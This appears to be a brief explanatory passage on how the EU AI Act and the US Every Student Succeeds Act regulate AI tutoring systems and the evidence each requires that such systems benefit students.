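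The European Union's binding AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, but a needlessly long lesson would probably not meet that threshold. It also bans most systems that infer students' emotions from biometric data, which would rule out rewarding a tutor for smiles detected by a webcam. Systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including those that use the results to steer a student's learning, count as high-risk. Their providers must meet requirements for risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but do not have to show that students learn more.

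In the United States, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 comes closer to requiring such evidence, but only for certain federal funds. Schools that spend school-improvement money under the Act must choose programmes backed by at least one well-designed study showing a statistically significant benefit. A correlational study can qualify if it controls for selection bias. The benefit may be to "student outcomes or other relevant outcomes", so the study need not have measured learning.
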